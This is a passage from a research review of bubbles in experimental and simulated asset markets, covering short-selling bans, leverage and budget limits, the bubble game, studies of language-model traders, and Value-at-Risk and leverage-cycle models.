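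Füllbrunn and Neugebauer conclude that short selling reduces the effect of borrowing but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence that some of the effect remains is stronger than the evidence that short selling reduces it. Average overpricing was lower when students could sell short, but in their first market the difference could easily be due to chance, whether or not they could borrow. Haruvy and Noussair's *The effect of short selling on bubbles and crashes* (2006) provides better evidence that short selling lowers prices, although in their experiments it didn't make prices follow fundamental value.

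A ban on short selling is also a position limit, since it sets the lowest permitted holding at zero. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's *Margin Trading Bans in Experimental Asset Markets* (2012) reports that banning borrowing brought prices closer to fundamental value, while banning short selling tended to move them further away. Both bans protect an agent's owner from losing more than the deposit. A platform that imposed both on every agent could therefore make each account safer but also reduce the selling that helps hold prices down.

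Borrowing also appeared to concentrate ownership slightly. The two largest holders had an average of 10.9 of the 18 shares with borrowing and 10.0 without it, but the difference was not significant on a second measure of concentration. Even without borrowing, two of the nine traders usually held more than half the stock, much like the optimists in the example.

Markets in which traders borrowed more had larger bubbles, but this correlation is hard to interpret because high prices allowed traders to borrow more. Falling prices triggered forced sales in four of the eight groups that could borrow but not sell short, and three traders went bankrupt.

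Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether borrowing inflates prices. In *The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices*, Duchêne, Guerci and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect from short selling or borrowing, because results varied so much between markets with the same rules. One possible reason for the conflict is that loans in their experiment stayed fixed during trading, whereas Füllbrunn and Neugebauer let the amount that traders could borrow rise and fall with the share price.

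*Leverage and Bubbles*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, found that more leverage did not produce larger bubbles when the total cash in the market was held constant. When the researchers replaced the debt that participants had to repay with a bonus that they could earn, bubbles were larger, which suggests that fear of default had made borrowers cautious. An AI agent might not share this fear, since its owner bears the loss.

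In *Leverage and Asset Prices*, Cipriani, Fostel and Houser (2020) compared two laboratory economies that differed only in whether people could borrow against a risky asset. Borrowing raised the asset's price by close to the amount that theory predicted. The increase came from the asset's use as collateral, which makes it worth more to a buyer who wants a loan, and the researchers distinguish this from the effect of a larger cash endowment or a simple credit line. This suggests that a leverage cap does more than limit cash. Borrowing also let people make mutually beneficial trades that they otherwise could not have made, so a strict leverage cap prevents some beneficial trades even when it lowers an inflated price.

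### Barring some traders from an asset

The strictest position limit is zero, which keeps a trader out of an asset. Regulators sometimes apply such limits to protect small investors or to restrict what banks may trade. *Can Restricting Participation Improve Market Efficiency?* (Liu and Houser, 2026) tested the effect on prices with 192 students in groups of four. The students sold two virtual goods to a computer, which always bought the same quantity of each, starting with the cheapest offers. In half of the groups, one seller could not sell the second good.

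Barring that seller from selling one of the goods raised the group's total revenue by 30% in one version of the experiment and 16% in another. The versions differed in how two of the sellers' costs for one good changed when they sold the other. Prices rose for both goods, including the one that all four students could still sell. Liu and Houser had predicted this from a theory in which sellers with different costs have unequal influence over prices and a restriction makes their influence more equal.

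The paper describes the result as greater efficiency, but it measures efficiency by the sellers' revenue, and the buyer paid more for the same goods. Removing one of four competitors would tend to raise prices anyway. The experiment also provides little evidence about bubbles, since the computer bought everything for its own use and nobody could resell. It does show that a limit on one trader can change prices for everyone else, and that the gains may go to the remaining competitors.

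### A known ceiling and the bubble game

A budget limit also caps the price, since no share can sell for more than $2,000 if no agent can spend more than that. In theory, a cap that everyone knows about should prevent speculation even at prices far below it. *The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2013) describes an experiment designed to test that theory.

Three players in turn may buy an asset that everybody knows is worthless. They decide without knowing whether they are first, second or third in line. The first price is a random power of ten, and each later price is ten times the one before. A player puts in only 1 euro, and an outside financier covers the rest. A player who buys and resells receives 10 euros, one who buys and can't resell gets nothing, and one who refuses to buy keeps the euro.

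Suppose the first price is always 1, so the three prices are 1, 10 and 100. A player who sees 100 must be last and should refuse to buy. A player who sees 10 can anticipate that refusal and should also refuse, and by the same reasoning so should the first player, who sees 1. This argument, called backward induction, also implies that no bubble should form in the standard 15-period market. It works under any finite ceiling if the players trust one another to follow it.

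A higher ceiling requires more steps of reasoning. If the first price can be as high as 10,000, the highest possible price is 1,000,000, and a player who sees a price of 1 needs six steps to conclude that buying is a mistake.

Without a ceiling, no player can be sure of being last, so the argument cannot start. At prices of 100 or more, there is a 3 in 7 chance that another player comes next. If everyone else buys, paying 1 euro brings an average return of 10 × 3/7, or about 4.30 euros, so a bubble can be rational.

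Moinas and Pouget had 234 business students play once each, and students speculated whether or not there was a price ceiling. Students offered a price of 1 or 10 could tell that they weren't last, and 77% of them bought when there was a ceiling, compared with 100% when there was none. Under the highest ceiling, 92% of the students who knew they weren't last bought, which was not significantly different from the share who bought without a ceiling. Students were more likely to buy when the offered price was further from the ceiling.

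Of the 29 students who saw the highest possible price, and therefore knew they could not resell, only three bought. Even a few such mistakes can make speculation profitable. A player who is sure to have a successor breaks even if that successor buys one time in ten, and three in 29 is slightly more. A model in which players sometimes make such mistakes explained the results better than one in which people underestimate how carefully others reason. Small mistakes near the highest price make buying more attractive one step earlier, which makes it even more attractive at the step before that.

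Practice reduced speculation only when the cap on the first price was low. In *Learning in Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Moinas and Pouget (2018) had 132 students play 10 or 20 rounds, with new partners each time. When the first price was always 1, the share of groups with no purchase rose from 30% in the first round to 80% in the tenth. When it could be as high as 10,000, the share in which all three players bought rose from about 30% to almost 70% over 20 rounds. Only 18 students, or six groups per round, played that longer version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but there was no sign that speculation was declining.

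The researchers argue that players near the ceiling have to learn first. Until they stop buying, players further down can profit by selling to them, and so learn from experience to speculate. In their simulations, learning eventually eliminated bubbles, but under the high ceiling some versions still had a lot of speculation after 1,000 rounds.

More reasoning doesn't reliably lead AI agents to speculate less, although they might seem better suited to backward induction than students. Saxena and colleagues ran their forecasting market with Qwen3-14B, whose written reasoning they could switch on or off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. Their market had different rules from the bubble game, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a known ceiling.

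Ordinary budget limits also let prices rise a long way. An agent with $2,000 can bid up to 40 times the price of a $50 share. If each buyer hopes to resell for 10% more, the price can go through 38 such increases before it passes the limit, so ruling out the first purchase takes dozens of steps of reasoning. The argument also requires agents to know one another's limits, and brokers don't normally publish how much their customers have deposited.

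## Language-model traders in laboratory-style markets

Most of the experiments so far used human traders, but several research teams have since run similar markets with language models instead. With the same starting money, some models trade almost exactly at fundamental value while others produce large bubbles. No one yet knows whether more or less money would change those results, so the evidence on budget limits for these agents is indirect.

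### The same budget, different prices

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, gave 20 copies of one model 100 units of cash and four shares each, then let them trade for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back each share for 14 units. The fundamental value was therefore 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equals 5% interest on 14.

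Henning and colleagues tested six models in three markets each, and ran 19 markets with people for comparison. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used the same starting amounts with 14 models over 20 periods, and did not allow borrowing or short selling. Both papers report the average squared gap between price and fundamental value. For some of the traders, the table shows the square root of that figure, a typical gap, as a percentage of the fundamental value of 14.

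| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People (average price across markets) | 148% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | |
| Grok-2 | 30% | |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 76% |
| GPT-4o Mini | | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | | under 1% |

All of these models mispriced the shares less than people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error was the opposite of a bubble, as it priced the shares well below 14 before correcting, with a typical gap of 13%. A cap on cash would have been the wrong remedy for this error, since the agents were already offering too little.

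GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both studies tested, stayed within about 6% of fundamental value in one study and deviated from it by more than 30% in the other, even though the cash, shares, dividends and interest were the same. The markets differed in length, and the instructions and model releases may have differed too, but nobody has isolated the cause. A model that trades close to fundamental value in one test may not do so in a slightly different one.

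Ouyang and Sui's agents had a hard budget. Four shares at 14 are worth 56, so the cash-to-asset ratio started at 100/56, or about 1.8. If nobody trades, an agent's cash after k periods is, on average:

cash = 100 × 1.05^k + 2.8 × (1.05^k − 1) / 0.05

The 2.8 is the average dividend on four shares. As in the student markets, trading does not change the average. The last column of the next table uses Noussair and Tucker's reasoning about optimists to show what fraction of the agents must be willing to buy to hold the price at 28, twice the fundamental value.

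| Periods completed | Cash per agent | Cash-to-asset ratio | Willing buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.8 | 53% |
| 10 | 198 | 3.5 | 36% |
| 20 | 358 | 6.4 | 24% |
| 30 (Henning and colleagues only) | 618 | 11.0 | 15% |

By period 20, about a quarter of the agents could hold the price at double its value.

Averaged over all the models, prices rose above 14 early, peaked and then fell back, even though cash kept growing. The extra cash late in the market was evidently not enough to sustain a bubble, perhaps because the buyback at 14 was getting close.

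The way the software enforced the budget may also have affected prices. When an agent's bids added up to more than its cash, the software cancelled the lowest bids first, which left the highest ones in the market. An operator could enforce the same budget by cancelling the highest bids first, which would put less upward pressure on the price.

Mixing models stabilized some markets and destabilized others. Ouyang and Sui paired models in markets with 12 agents of each. The typical gap for GPT-4o Mini fell from 74% in markets with only its own copies to 52% in mixed ones, while for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 2% to 21%. Henning and colleagues put four agents of each of their six models into one market. Prices stayed near fundamental value in two of the three runs, and the third had a bubble that peaked lower than is typical with human traders.

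The agents in those mixed runs earned very little from trading. Average final wealth ranged from 669 to 690 across the six models, and an agent that never traded could have expected about 674.

### Why agents overpay

Ouyang and Sui found that language-model traders share two biases with human investors. One is the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents with a gain were up to 5 percentage points more likely to sell more than they bought. This bias should dampen a bubble, since it adds sellers as the price rises.

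The other bias, extrapolation, works in the opposite direction. After the price rose by 10% in one period, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, even though their instructions gave the fundamental value as 14 at all times. Like the students who had seen a table of values, the agents knew what the asset was worth but did not trade at that price.

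The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who may expect a price to rise but never get around to buying. If this holds outside the laboratory, a budget limit may restrain agents more often than it restrains people, because an agent that expects a rise usually places the order.

Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model read the agents' written notes and score them from 0 to 1 on 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for buying to resell at a higher price was about 0.2 higher than at other times, and the score for following momentum rose almost as much. Many agents apparently recognised that the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway. However, the comparison counts any price above 14 as a bubble, so it includes some trivial overpricing.

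An excess of bids over offers in one period predicted a higher price in the next. A budget limit could directly reduce this excess, since agents cannot bid money they don't have.

Earlier models followed trends too. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), an earlier study by three members of the *Machine Spirits* team, found that GPT-3.5 agents forecast further increases because the price had been rising. Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) reported more reassuring results from herding experiments, where agents relied mostly on their own private information and made more rational decisions than people. Agents in the asset markets had no private information about the shares' value, so the price history may have influenced them more.

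### A market without budgets

The agents in Saxena and colleagues' experiment never bought anything. Each of the six agents advised an imaginary pension fund by forecasting the next price, and the researchers calculated the current price from the forecasts:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and dividing by 1.05 accounts for 5% interest. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If every agent forecasts 200, the price is only 193. Forecasts therefore have to keep rising to sustain a bubble. If the agents expect the gap between price and fundamental value to grow by 5% each period, it does, and no agent has a reason to change its forecast. Most of the models' bubbles grew faster than 5% per period, except those of OpenAI's o3.

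The imaginary funds never run out of money, however high the forecasts go. The only limit is a cap of 1,000 on each forecast, which agents learn about only if they try to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in markets of identical agents, including the six from the mixed market described earlier. The table shows eight of the models and the human subjects.

| Traders | Average overpricing | Peak overpricing | Runs with a bubble | Periods for price to halve after peak |
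|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 617% | 1,421% | 100% | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 608% | 1,490% | 100% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 325% | 1,432% | 100% | 8.6 |
| People | 240% | 1,216% | 83% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 212% | 613% | 40% | 12.3 |
| o3 | 142% | 1,250% | 100% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% | 58% | 0% | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 2% | 0% | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

These bubbles were far larger than those in the markets with budgets, but budgets may not explain the difference, because the two kinds of market also differ in their rules, their models and what they pay agents to do. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst performers in Ouyang and Sui's market but had no bubble here, partly because a bubble here requires a price five times fundamental value. In Ouyang and Sui's market, where fundamental value is 14, that would mean a price of 70. Even the worst model there was typically only about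 11 away from fundamental value.

When nothing else stopped a bubble, the hidden ceiling limited its size but did not prevent it. If every forecast is at the ceiling of 1,000, the price is 1,003/1.05 = 955, which is 1,492% too high. OLMO-Think's bubbles peaked at 1,490% on average, so they reached the ceiling, and those of o3-mini and Qwen3-14B came close.

In theory, the price should drop to 60 as soon as everyone learns of the ceiling. After a peak, the price halved in about three periods when o3 or people traded, but in almost 14 when o3-mini did. Agents that discovered a limit did not reliably return to trading at fundamental value.

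Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but do not work out the fundamental value. This would explain why Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with its written reasoning switched on. Ouyang and Sui report that *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (Cartea, Drouard and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning effort reduced speculation in a sequential bubble game but did not eliminate it. The two results are compatible if a model needs some reasoning to see that a trend can continue and more to see why it must end.

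Some capable models may also have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-3-Flash and a few others could identify the original 2008 human experiment from the instructions alone. None of them could report how high prices rose in its bubbles, but an unfamiliar asset would still be a better test of whether these models can work out fundamental value.

The mixed markets suggest that position limits may not always prevent bubbles. Lugovskyy and colleagues' cap on holdings seemed to work by reducing the influence of the most optimistic traders. In this forecasting market, every agent already has one-sixth of the influence on the price. Bubbles still formed in about half of the mixed runs, because models whose forecasts were stable among their own copies changed their forecasts when mixed with other models.

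If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, but it went well beyond that. Spreading influence evenly among traders helps hold the price down only if those with lower forecasts keep them low as the price rises.

To study this adaptation, the researchers put one capable agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both came to follow the trend, but Gemini-3-Flash also predicted the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points per period out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.

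Replacing one of the six Qwen3-14B agents with a different model changed the shape of the bubble. With one Gemini-3-Flash agent, the price took 5.9 periods to halve after its peak, compared with 8.6 in markets of Qwen3-14B alone. With one GPT-5 Mini agent, the bubble took 9.2 periods to form instead of 6.6.

The payment rule partly explains why capable models joined the bubble. Agents earned points for accurate forecasts and got nothing if they missed the price by more than 7, so forecasting 60 during a bubble earned nothing. A trader with a budget can instead sell the shares and collect interest. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily capable models join a bubble, although some of Ouyang and Sui's agents could also do this and still bought to resell.

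### The closest tests of limits

The survey *Agentic Trading* covers 185 studies of AI trading up to September 2026, but no published experiment appears to have varied the cash, holdings or leverage of language-model traders while keeping everything else the same. A simple way to do this would be to change the starting cash in Ouyang and Sui's market, which is 100. Raising it to 1,120 would give a cash-to-asset ratio of 20, the level at which Noussair and Tucker found bubbles in every human market. Lowering it to 28 would give a ratio of 0.5.

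The closest thing to a test concerns market crashes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three recent models a position of 300 shares in each of 108 market situations and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. (This is Nitesh Saxena, not Maxime Saxena, who led *Machine Spirits*.) Some situations included a fake headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold whenever it appeared, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

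Wang and Saxena then used the probabilities they had measured to simulate agents trading an asset worth $100. They counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. A few cautious-looking sales of $30,000 each would hardly move the price, but hundreds within four minutes overwhelmed the other traders.

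Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed these crashes. The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and barred it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The cap probably contributed little, since every agent started with 300 shares and the crash risk came from selling. The loss limit can stop a crash because once the price drops by 3%, agents that have not yet sold can no longer sell.

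That loss limit leaves the agent's owner holding the shares, whereas an ordinary stop-loss order sells when a loss reaches a set level and would have added to the crash. Such a limit can therefore protect the market while exposing the owner to a larger loss. If the headline had been true, the owner could have lost far more than 3%.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) estimates that weakening the effect of leverage in a simulated Bitcoin market would lower the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. A language model set the behaviour of the four types of simulated trader but did not trade. The estimate came from an analysis of the simulated data, not from new runs with a leverage cap.

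### Changing the instructions instead

Ouyang and Sui tested a different remedy, changing the agents' prompts. For each of the 20 kinds of reasoning, they wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave the same instruction to every agent in a market. The table shows the results for six of them. Without any added instruction, the figure was 16.96.

| Kind of reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
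|---|---|---|
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

These figures are almost certainly average prices. The paper's text describes them as scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1. If so, the shares were overpriced by 21% without an added instruction. Discouraging extrapolation reduced the overpricing to 5%, while encouraging agents to believe in a new era raised it to 61%.

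Choosing the right instruction is harder than these successes suggest. Of the 20 discouraging instructions, 11 had no clear effect on the price. The instruction that brought the price closest to 14 encouraged loss aversion, the bias of weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Someone trying to make the agents more rational would probably have discouraged that bias.

Prompts have one clear advantage over budget and position limits, because they can change how an agent values the asset. A limit on buying can reduce overpricing only by restricting demand, and it may make underpricing worse, as the permanent cap on holdings did among students. An instruction to focus on fundamental value could in principle correct both errors. Such an instruction was easy to follow in an experiment where the value was always 14, but it would be much harder to follow with a real company's shares. A $2,000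 budget works even if no one knows what the shares are worth.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents. Their results come from markets where every agent received the same instruction, so they don't show what would happen if only some agents did. The experiments with Gemini-3-Flash suggest that a capable agent may stop trading on fundamental value when following the trend pays better. Its owner may prefer this and could write a prompt that encourages momentum trading. A regulator would have to inspect private prompts to detect this.

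Instructions to be careful can also fail. Wang and Saxena gave two of their models a longer prompt in which a simulated risk manager urged them to protect capital. Given a negative headline, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases, and Luna in at least 20. Selling may well have looked like protecting capital, and it was reasonable for one account. It became dangerous only because hundreds of other accounts sold too.

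A hard limit doesn't depend on the model's compliance if separate software enforces it. Wang and Saxena checked the published code of seven academic trading systems and found none that enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. In one of them, TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a number the model wrote into its own report.

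## Leverage and risk limits in simulated markets

Wang and Saxena's loss limit stopped simulated crashes by preventing agents from selling. Many common limits instead make traders sell as prices fall, so the form of a limit can matter as much as its size.

Suppose a fund holds assets of 100 against debts of 80, which leaves 20 of its own money and puts it exactly at its lender's leverage cap of 5. If prices fall 5%, the assets are worth 95, the fund's own money drops to 15 and its leverage rises to 6.3. It may now hold only 75, so it must sell 20, about a fifth of its holdings, and repay debt with the proceeds. If those sales push prices down another 5%, it must sell 15 more.

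When a fund is at its leverage cap and prices fall, the amount it must sell equals the value of its holdings before the fall, times the percentage fall, times one less than the cap. If the holdings were worth 100, a 5% fall would force a sale of 5 at a cap of 2 and 45 at a cap of 10. A trader without debt has a leverage of 1, so a fall in prices never forces it to sell.

A cap on the number of units does not force the fund to sell when the price drops. If the fund owns 100 units and may hold 100, it still complies. However, this cap protects the lender less. The fund's leverage stays at 6.3, and a further 16% fall in the price would wipe out the fund's own money.

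Economists study these effects with agent-based models, simulations in which many agents follow set rules and their trades set the market price. The simulations can run for tens of thousands of periods, long enough to produce many crashes, and researchers can change one limit while keeping everything else the same.

### How a leverage cap can cause crashes

In *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009) simulated a market for one asset with a fundamental value of 1. Some traders buy and sell almost at random, with a slight pull toward that value. The others are ten investment funds that know the value and buy only when the price is below it. A bank lends to the funds without interest, up to a leverage cap. Each fund's holding depends on the mispricing, which is the fundamental value minus the price.

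| Price | Value of the fund's holding |
|---|---|
| Above fundamental value | 0 |
| Below fundamental value | aggression × mispricing × fund's own money |
| Low enough for the fund to reach its cap | leverage cap × fund's own money |

Aggression ranges from 5 to 50 and sets how strongly a fund responds to a low price. With an aggression of 50 and a leverage cap of 10, a fund has a leverage of 2.5 at a price of 0.95 and 5 at 0.90, and it reaches the cap at 0.80. If the price falls further, the bank makes a margin call, demanding that the fund repay part of its loan, and the fund has to sell just when the asset is cheapest and it would most like to buy.

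Funds without debt steady this market because they buy as the price falls or, at worst, keep what they have. Price changes then roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With leverage capped at 10, most price changes are smaller than they are without debt, but very large falls are much more common.

Crashes in the model build up during calm periods. The most aggressive funds borrow most and earn the highest returns, so they grow and attract more money from investors, which raises average leverage. Then a dip in demand from the random traders, no larger than many others, pushes a fund over its leverage cap, and its sales push other funds over theirs. The largest price falls all came when at least one fund was at its cap.

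Thurner and colleagues also measured how quickly falls become rarer as they get larger. With a leverage cap of 10, a fall of twice the size was about six times as rare. For American stocks the figure is about eight, which the model matches at a cap of roughly 7.5. Large falls become rare much faster under a normal distribution.

Lower caps produced fewer extreme falls, so the results don't favour unlimited borrowing. But funds comply with a cap by selling, which is a problem when the market is falling. Thurner and colleagues point out that there would be no feedback if funds never sold into a falling market and instead handed their shares to the bank when they failed. The demand rule can also make funds sell, because it ties each holding to the fund's own money. Even without a cap, a fund with an aggression of 10 would start selling once the price fell below about 0.68.

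Competition also pushes leverage up. When nine funds had a leverage cap of 3 and the tenth had a higher one, the tenth earned better returns and attracted more money. Owners of AI agents could be similarly tempted to loosen limits during a calm period.

### A risk limit that seemed to help

Many banks and funds limit their estimated risk as well as their leverage. Value-at-Risk is the loss that an investment should exceed only rarely, for example in 1% of periods. Kerbl (2010), in *Regulatory Medicine Against Financial Market Instability*, added a Value-at-Risk limit to a similar model. Written as a loss per unit of money invested, the formula is:

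Value-at-Risk = 2.33 × standard deviation of recent returns − average recent return

In a normal distribution, the worst 1% of returns are at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An agent's own money must cover a loss of this size, called the Value-at-Risk, so its leverage can be at most 1 / Value-at-Risk. If returns average zero with a standard deviation of 5%, Value-at-Risk is 2.33 × 5% = 11.65% and the maximum leverage is about 8.6. If the standard deviation doubles, the maximum leverage halves.

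Kerbl simulated 150 agents with a fixed leverage cap of 10, then added the risk limit, a ban on short selling and a 0.3% tax on trades, separately and together. The table shows how much each rule alone changed the results. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and kurtosis measures how much extreme falls stand out from ordinary ones.

| | No added rule | Risk limit | Short-selling ban | Tax |
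|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares traded per agent per period | 0.824 | −0.006 | −0.133 | −0.112 |
| Volatility (%) | 2.677 | −0.010 | −0.046 | +0.022 |
| Kurtosis | 2.16 | −0.186 | +0.344 | −0.400 |
| Defaults per run | 310.9 | −9.7 | −84.8 | −3.2 |

Only the risk limit improved all three measures, reducing volatility by 0.4%, kurtosis by 9% and defaults by 3%. These benefits were small. Kerbl calls the limit beneficial from every perspective, but leaves out the slight drop in trading.

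The short-selling ban prevented 27% of defaults, even though only 5% of the agents ever sold short. The ban also made extreme falls more likely, because bubbles grew larger without short sellers to push prices down. Adding the tax to the ban more than offset this increase.

The risk limit probably had little effect because it was seldom stricter than the fixed leverage cap of 10. At the model's usual volatility of 2.7%, the risk limit allows leverage of about 16. It falls below 10 only when volatility exceeds about 4.3%.

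Kerbl also tried higher taxes, which make prices more volatile. The table gives average volatility in the runs without a short-selling ban.

| Tax | Without risk limit | With risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68% | 2.67% |
| 0.3% | 2.70% | 2.69% |
| 1% | 2.91% | 2.88% |
| 2% | 3.11% | 4.63% |
| 3% | 3.35% | 8.90% |
| 5% | 4.24% | 19.15% |

The tax alone raised volatility only moderately, and prices became wildly unstable only when the risk limit was also in force. Kerbl attributes the extreme results to an overdose of the tax, but the tax probably made prices volatile enough for the risk limit to force sales, which then raised volatility further. If so, the risk limit did serious harm in a volatile market, even though it had helped slightly in a calm one.

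### Limits that make everyone sell at once

Thurner and colleagues compared a fixed leverage cap with one that banks lowered after ten volatile periods. The adjustable cap was never higher than the fixed one, but it led to more defaults when the fixed cap was between 7 and 15, because lowering it for every fund at once caused heavy selling when the market was already volatile.

Poledna, Thurner and colleagues (2013), in *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, extended the model to include short selling and a rule based on Basel II, an international standard for controlling banks' risks. When volatility is above a benchmark, the rule lowers the cap, though never below 1:

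leverage cap = highest cap × benchmark volatility / recent volatility

The fund in the first example had to sell 20 after a 5% price fall. If the fall also raises volatility from the benchmark to 25% above it, the cap drops from 5 to 4. The fund may then hold only 4 × 15 = 60 and must sell 35. A fund at its cap would also have to sell if volatility rose without any fall in price.

Poledna and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed cap, using 100 runs of 50,000 periods at each level of leverage. They call the fixed cap "unregulated", so their results don't show how either limit compares with having no limit.

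The most aggressive fund defaulted less often under the Basel II rule than under the fixed cap when the highest cap was below about 11, and more often when it was above that. Under the fixed cap, the fund's risk of default stopped rising at a cap of about 8. The funds had grown large enough to keep the price close to fundamental value, which left them less reason to borrow. Their average leverage fell from almost 2 at a cap of 5 to about 1.5 at caps above 10. Under the Basel II rule, average leverage stayed near 2, and sudden cuts in the cap forced funds to sell at the same time.

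Banks lost less under the Basel II rule at every level of leverage, even at levels where more funds failed. A lender looking only at its own accounts could therefore judge the rule a success while the market became less stable. Poledna and colleagues also tested requiring funds to buy options that insured the bank against loss. The options eliminated the bank's losses by design, but at high leverage funds again defaulted more often than under the fixed cap.

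*The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) found that a Value-at-Risk limit can produce repeated bubbles and crashes. In the model, a bank always borrows as much as the limit allows. Calm prices lower the measured risk, so the bank borrows more to buy assets, which raises prices. Eventually a small disturbance raises the measured risk, and the bank has to sell. Measured risk is lowest just before the crash. A simplified version with one bank, one asset and no randomness still produced irregular cycles.

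Prices swung much less when the bank did not adjust its debt. Aymanns and Farmer use this case only as a comparison, because such a bank's leverage would eventually drift high enough to bankrupt it.

They also tested ways to calm the cycle. Letting the bank borrow more when measured risk was high made prices stable under a wider range of conditions, but it could also feed a bubble, because a sharp rise in price also raises measured risk. Another rule loosened the limit after prices fell and tightened it after they rose, much as Lugovskyy and colleagues suggested for caps on holdings. At moderate strength it reduced price variation by about a factor of ten, but when the regulator reacted too strongly, prices varied nearly as much as without the rule.

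A fixed leverage cap also damped the cycle if it was low enough. A cap above the leverage the bank would choose anyway had no effect.

### Why the models disagree

Kerbl's favourable result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. Kerbl tested the risk limit only with a fixed leverage cap of 10, and Poledna and colleagues' rule also reduced defaults at that level. The models still differ in several ways that affect how much forced selling a limit causes.

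| | Kerbl | Poledna and colleagues | Aymanns and Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders under the limit | 150 agents | 10 funds | 1 bank |
| Estimates of the asset's value | Different | Identical | Not applicable |
| How traders measure volatility | Over 10 to 50 periods, depending on the agent | Over the same 10 periods | Moving average |
| When the limit tightens borrowing | When volatility is unusually high | Except in calm periods | All the time |
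| Result | Slight benefit | Benefit at low leverage, harm at high leverage | Repeated bubbles and crashes |

Similarity among traders makes forced selling more dangerous. Poledna and colleagues' funds use the same estimate of value and the same measure of volatility, so they buy together and later lose their borrowing capacity together. Giving the funds different estimates of value made their behaviour less synchronized. Kerbl's agents differ in both respects, and Kerbl asks whether the benefit would survive if they measured risk in more similar ways. AI agents that run the same model and measure risk with the same software would be more like Poledna and colleagues' funds.

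The effect of a limit also depends on whether traders treat it as a target. The funds in Thurner and colleagues' model borrow only when the asset is cheap, so they reach their caps only occasionally. Aymanns and Farmer's bank always borrows up to its limit, so it buys whenever the limit loosens. An AI agent told to use its full budget would behave more like the bank.

None of these studies changed the assumptions one at a time across the competing models, so they don't show which difference matters most.

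### How forced selling spreads between assets

Forced sales can also spread a crash from one asset to others. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) simulates 50 funds with overlapping holdings in 50 assets. It models the other traders on those active in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and quickly recovered.

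A large seller causes a crash in one asset. Any fund whose leverage rises too far above its starting level then sells some of everything it owns until its leverage is back down. Small increases in leverage could take the market from almost no funds failing to nearly every fund failing.

In the simulations, crashes almost stopped spreading when lenders let funds exceed their borrowing limit by more than 3% before having to sell. With less slack, crashes could spread within minutes, which would leave people little time to intervene. Suppose a fund at its limit has borrowed 3 for every 1 of its own money. If the lender lets this ratio rise by 1%, a price fall of about 0.25% triggers sales. If the lender lets it rise by 3%, the price must fall by about 0.7%.

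Paulin and colleagues also tested an order limit in a market with one asset, capping the size of a seller's orders at a percentage of the past minute's trading volume. At any given pace of selling, crashes almost never happened when orders were below a certain size. But two sellers have the same effect as one that sells twice as fast, so a cap that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for many. A cap tied to recent volume can also loosen during a crash, because the seller's own orders add to the volume.

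Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, calculated how far the price can fall before a borrower has to sell. The answer depends on leverage and on the maintenance margin, the smallest share of the assets that must be the borrower's own money:

margin buffer = (1 / leverage − maintenance margin) / (1 − maintenance margin)

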